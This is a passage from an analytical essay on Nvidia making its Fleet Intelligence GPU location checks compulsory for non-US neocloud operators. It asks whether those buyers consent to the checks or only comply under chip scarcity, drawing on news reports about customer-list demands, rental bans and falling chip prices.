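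Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory only for neoclouds outside the United States. This fits the pattern in the earlier cases, since these customers have less power to refuse than the hyperscalers. Nvidia may instead have chosen them because it thought smuggling was most likely there, or it may have had both reasons. Its announcement does not make clear which.

Buyers who dislike a control that needs new hardware could also keep using older chips, though they would fall behind as faster ones appeared. O'Gara and colleagues warn that each year of delay adds to the pool of chips without such controls. Software such as Fleet Intelligence doesn't leave buyers this option, because Nvidia can require them to run it on machines they already own as a condition of buying more.

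### Consent and compliance under scarcity

A buyer consents to a feature if they would accept it even when free to refuse without consequence. Sales reports don't distinguish these buyers from those who comply only because the supplier would otherwise withhold the chips.

Nvidia now has several ways to penalise refusal. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company requires neoclouds to submit lists of their customers before it allocates any chips, and that it can take chips back if a data centre runs late. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers of Nvidia's chips have told neoclouds they will not supply any GPUs to a neocloud that rents any capacity to Chinese companies. That is stricter than the new US rule, which requires a licence only above a set amount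 of computing. The reseller who promised to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval was describing compliance, although he also thought additional safeguards were a good idea.

The shortage that gives Nvidia this power may be easing. Rents under multi-year contracts for some of its most advanced chips fell by 30% to 40% within a few weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). One cause was the new export rule, which left extra chips on the American market. But Elon Musk said that prices for the large clusters used to train AI models were still rising, and Faisal says demand still exceeds supply.

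If chips become plentiful, neoclouds will find it easier to bargain over the software or buy from someone else, so their behaviour then would be better evidence of consent than anything they do during a shortage. Voluntary installation was a better measure until 30 November 2026. Fleet Intelligence had been largely opt-in, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*, so most operators who installed it presumably wanted it. But they had agreed to a tool for finding faults, and may feel differently about one that supplies records for government audits.
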